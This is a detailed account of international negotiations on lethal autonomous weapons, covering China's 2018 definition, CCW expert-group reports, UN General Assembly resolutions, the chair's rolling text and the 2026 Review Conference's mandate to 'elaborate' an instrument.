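China says it supports a ban, and it does not share Russia's confidence in existing law. It has questioned whether national weapons reviews are enough and has pointed to the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. In 2018, however, it listed five essential features of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention or control throughout a task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios, and targets", and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations.

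Since all five features are essential, a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside the definition. The Harpy is excluded because it does not learn. A drone that hunted people by itself but had an off switch would also be excluded, as would one that could not be recalled but attacked only armoured vehicles. Few commanders would want a weapon that met the whole definition, since they could neither aim nor stop it. Humanitarian law also already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. China's own CH-901 and WS-43, which can reportedly find targets by themselves, would be unaffected unless they also had the other features.

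The definition is at least clear, and a narrow ban that the major powers joined could be a first step towards a wider one. But such a ban could also let governments say they had dealt with the problem. Bode and colleagues think China worries mostly about its rivals, and especially about a technologically superior United States using such weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". If so, China has good reason to want American weapons restricted, but this definition would restrict hardly any of them.

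### The 2021 Review Conference and the 2023 report

The parties had planned to settle the group's direction at the Sixth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 13 December 2021, but the experts had little to present by then. In April 2021 they had finished their work for 2020 without agreeing on a substantive report. They met three more times that year, with the last session ending on 8 December, and according to Digital Watch they could not agree even on how to describe their discussions. The options still ranged from a treaty to no new legal measures.

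Many states wanted the conference to order negotiations on binding rules. The United States and Russia opposed such rules, and because decisions required consensus, either could have blocked a negotiating mandate alone. The conference instead told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022. The mandate mentioned the CCW's existing protocols as an example, which treaty supporters could read as encouragement, but it did not commit states to writing a new protocol.

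Russia's invasion of Ukraine made even this harder. Russian procedural objections took up much of the group's time in 2022, and the experts met informally for the last three of their five days in March. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists ten working papers, including a complete draft of a sixth protocol from eleven states, such as Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Its conclusions take up less than a page and mostly repeat that states and people must obey the law.

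The group achieved more in May 2023. It said in its report that states must not deploy an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with international law, and must ensure compliance throughout a weapon's life cycle. It also said that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators properly, and that any description of these weapons should allow for future technology. The limits closely resembled those the Red Cross had proposed two years earlier, and governments that rejected a treaty had now accepted them as ways of obeying existing law. The group did not adopt the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people or decide whether any new rules should be binding.

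### Treaties outside the convention

Governments had avoided the consensus rule before. Canada led the Ottawa process, which produced the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines. Norway and Ireland led the Oslo process, which produced the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area.

More than 160 states joined the mine treaty, and they have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. More than 110 joined the cluster-munitions treaty, and its members had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. But the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty. Russia and Ukraine, which also stayed out of the cluster-munitions treaty, have used cluster munitions against each other, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the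 mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which shows that powers outside a treaty can weaken it by making its members feel unsafe.

The other way to avoid the need for consensus is to go through the UN General Assembly, which can act by a two-thirds majority. States did this for the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 and the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. Its supporters value it for stigmatizing nuclear weapons, while critics doubt that it puts any pressure on governments convinced that they need them.

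Bode and colleagues recommend that a group of states, perhaps from the Global South, start a similar process for autonomous weapons even without the main developers. They expect Russia to stay away from any forum where it cannot block proposals. Such a treaty could set a standard for judging the armies of states that have not signed it. It would probably achieve less at first than the mine treaty did, because compliance would be harder to check.

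### The General Assembly votes

Austria took the subject to the General Assembly in 2023. That October, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. On 1 November the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Computer Weekly, 2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December with 152 votes in favour.

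The resolution only put the subject on the next year's agenda and asked the Secretary-General to collect views. Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed it because every UN member can speak in the Assembly and raise matters that the Geneva talks had neglected, such as human rights law and the risk of an arms race.

A second resolution set up talks in New York in 2025 that were open to all states. The committee vote in November 2024 was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In the full Assembly on 2 December, the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the increase to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, whose votes in favour had been missing from the committee's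 count, so it does not reflect a change in opinion.

The third resolution, in 2025, asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It passed in committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and in the full Assembly by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, joined Russia in voting against this one. It also opposed a separate resolution on military AI more generally, which it said risked taking an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it.

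In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. When the CCW's next Review Conference met in November, the Austrian newspaper Heute, in *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot*, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the countries blocking binding rules.

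Each of these resolutions won well over 129 votes, which is two thirds of the UN's 193 members. But none of them binds any state, and voting for one does not commit a state to sign a treaty. The United States voted in favour twice while opposing binding rules in Geneva. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly prepared to pursue one outside the CCW. He thinks whether they do so depends on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the majority has the political will to move elsewhere.

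## From a draft text to an undecided instrument, 2024 to 2026

While the General Assembly voted in New York, the expert group in Geneva was drafting. In November 2023 the CCW parties had told it to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The Dutch government called this "a carefully crafted formula" in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

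An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a handbook, and the elements were paragraphs that might go into any of these. Austria could therefore regard the work as drafting a protocol, while Russia could take part without accepting that there should ever be one. But a government opposed to a treaty had reason to fight over every "must", in case the text later became law.

The parties also gave the group a three-year mandate, up from one year for the previous mandate, with thirty days of formal meetings. A Pakistani delegate recalled that at the end of the 2023 session, at one or two in the morning, delegations were going through the draft asking what each could accept, and they "ended up deleting almost everything from the report" (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Software produces the UN's transcripts of these meetings, so the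 quoted wording may be slightly off.

### How the rolling text worked

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wanted to avoid another such night, so at the second session of 2024 he put forward his own draft, combining proposals from many governments. It had five "boxes", on the characterisation of the weapons, existing law, prohibitions and human control, risk, and accountability. Diplomats called it a rolling text because he redrafted it as delegations commented on each box. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists full versions from November 2024 and May 2025, and partial revisions made during the sessions. Two more versions followed in December 2025 and June 2026.

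In den Bosch thought this method moved delegations from political positions to legal and technical detail. But the December version opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a delegation could still accept a paragraph in March and strike it out in September.

On 5 September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text, which they called a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. France and Germany joined the statement, but the United Kingdom did not. Article 36, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, welcomed the statement but thought it "possible (bordering on likely)" that Russia, the United States or others would veto negotiations or insist on something other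 than a legal instrument.

A year later 76 states supported negotiations, as Human Rights Watch reported in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough to open negotiations.

### The December 2025 version

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target, or if it can be used without killing anyone. This characterisation covers the Harpy, whose crew choose a type of radar signal but not the individual radar. It is also far wider than China's 2018 definition, which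 requires that the weapon learn by itself and be impossible to stop.

Some observers feared that the word "identify", which In den Bosch had put back after an earlier version omitted it, would narrow the text, as Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. If a weapon must perform all three tasks for the text to cover it, a state might argue that a person who supplies a target's description has already identified it. In den Bosch added the sentence about parameters to rule out that argument.

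Most of the prohibitions repeat existing law. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, and they may not direct autonomous weapons at civilians. The most useful prohibition covers weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. A lawyer could derive this from older rules, but it gives a commander a definite question to answer before launch. A Harpy crew would find it hard to answer without knowing what stood near the radars in their search area.

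The draft text would also bar states from making or acquiring weapons that they could not use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch took this exception from the cluster-munitions treaty. Critics told him that his text left out the treaty's requirement that states report what they keep.

On the human role, the text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins the American term from 2019 to the one the Americans had resisted. Unlike the 2019 principles, it explains what this involves. States should:

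- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself;
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
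- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

Read literally, the last item would rule out weapons that target soldiers, as the Red Cross wanted. At a consultation in January 2026, some observers still asked for an explicit ban on targeting people, so they evidently did not rely on that reading. The word "should" also introduces the whole list, so a state could treat it as advice.

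The rules on risk also use the word "should". States should review weapons for legality, repeat the review after significant modifications, test them in realistic simulations and train the people who use them. They should also, "as much as possible", prevent and mitigate bias in data and the automation bias that contributed to the Patriot accidents. Several observers objected that reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations.

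The rules on accountability are firmer. People and states remain responsible for their decisions, and states "must" have internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. But each state investigates itself and does not have to share its findings with other governments.

### The September 2026 report

At the March 2026 session Belgium warned against a "deleting through consensus spree". Its representative said that delegations that wanted strong rules had already made large concessions, and that it was time for others to show the same flexibility. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that In den Bosch expected states to miss the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty.

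UNODA (2026) dates the first draft of the group's final report to 7 July. The draft still included the prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects and a paragraph requiring that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, both of which a Red Cross working paper highlighted (ICRC, 2026). The group's final session began on 31 August. On Friday 4 September, with the text unfinished, In den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for continuing past a deadline without formally acknowledging that it has passed. The group then adopted its report by consensus.

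The characterisation survived, with an exception for weapons whose specific targets and timing are decided by the people planning or carrying out the attack. That could have become a large loophole, so In den Bosch put his reading on record before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. Under that reading, the exception still applies if personnel choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon picks among its members, the weapon is still autonomous. The characterisation would therefore cover the Harpy and a drone sent to look for tanks, but not a drone sent against one known tank column. The group had also considered and rejected proposals to judge a weapon by its purpose or main function, so the test is what the weapon can do.

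Other parts of the text became weaker. The Red Cross later complained that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but did not get into the final text. States' duty to ensure that weapons can be stopped or neutralised now applies only where feasible. Delegates also spoke of "control and human judgment" where the December text had "human judgement and control". If the transcripts are right, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", and a state could argue that software may supply some of it.

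Some changes went the other way. The wording on legal reviews changed from "should" to "must", and the passage on bias again mentions AI models, a reference In den Bosch had removed in December. But Türkiye put on record that "must" only reflects obligations a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to the 1977 protocol that requires such reviews, so on its reading the stronger word may add no obligation for Türkiye.

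Austria blamed "a few delegations", which it did not name, for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. During the final session, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that, according to two diplomatic sources, the United States and Russia were proposing late changes and deletions. The Russian mission did not comment. Human Rights Watch also named both countries. The evidence that they weakened the text is fairly good, but it does not show which country asked for which deletion.

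In den Bosch called the outcome "a monumental result" the following week, when he presented it to diplomats preparing the Review Conference. Austria replied that it was "quite below our expectations", although agreement on the core elements was "no minor feat" (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The two were judging the report by different standards. It is a clear advance on the 2019 principles, which did not describe an autonomous weapon, but it retreats from the draft of nine months earlier on some of the points that would have constrained armies most.

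Austria, Russia and Türkiye had all joined the consensus. Austria concluded that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing and that the conference should order negotiations. Russia welcomed the report too, but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". Türkiye had already said that the work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

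### The dispute over observers

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, with Julian Thöni of Switzerland presiding. Russia blocked the agenda the same day in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

This dispute was an old one. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting unless the rules restricted observers, and the meeting went ahead informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The 2025 meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes. Observers cannot block anything in the CCW, but they publish accounts of what governments say there, and at least some of the bargaining in 2026 took place in private.

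The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. It also failed to agree on the opening part of its declaration or to formally review how the convention was working, but it did reach a decision on autonomous weapons.

### Three proposed mandates

The United States had submitted its proposal on 4 November, calling for a non-binding text that governments could revise as technology changed and apply at once, without ratification. It repeated that autonomy can spare civilians, and argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is reasonable, but the point about speed is hard to reconcile with the US timetable, which allowed five years for the work, with a first version by the end of 2029.

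Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. They argued that the group should settle the remaining questions in negotiations instead of debating them all again. A third proposal, in the conference's own papers, gave negotiators until 2028.

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
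| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

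### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva group that supports a treaty, and some of what he reports comes from informal talk outside the meetings.

By Thursday evening, he writes, the main parts of the proposal for a protocol by 2028 were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. "Consider and formulate" was an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Nobody seemed to know what that was, since the CCW is itself a framework convention.

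Supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The instrument no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone, leaving a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

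Other reports support this outline. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes repeated Russian objections on Friday and a draft that already put off binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the talks broke down just before 5 a.m. after failing to overcome Russia's objections. Løvold also heard that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If so, the majority was making concessions to someone who had no authority to accept them.

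The American role is less clear. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States both got what they wanted, but the United States had wanted an explicitly non-binding text and five years to write it, and it got neither. In his account of the last hours, only Russia objects to particular words. The United States may not have needed to object while Russia was doing so.

### What the parties decided

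The conference endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to turn them into an instrument, again without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, the group is to recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties that November.

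This goes further than the 2023 mandate, because the group now has to write the instrument itself. But the group must adopt its report by consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol can block the recommendation in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity but saw the large majority in favor of negotiations as a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Løvold thinks states serious about rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW.

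Japan's position suggests why some governments would rather stay. In 2024 it told the UN that it wanted "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones, and that the states with the most advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 defends this on grounds of national interest, arguing that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons. That is a serious argument for patience, provided those states eventually accept rules that limit what they can do.
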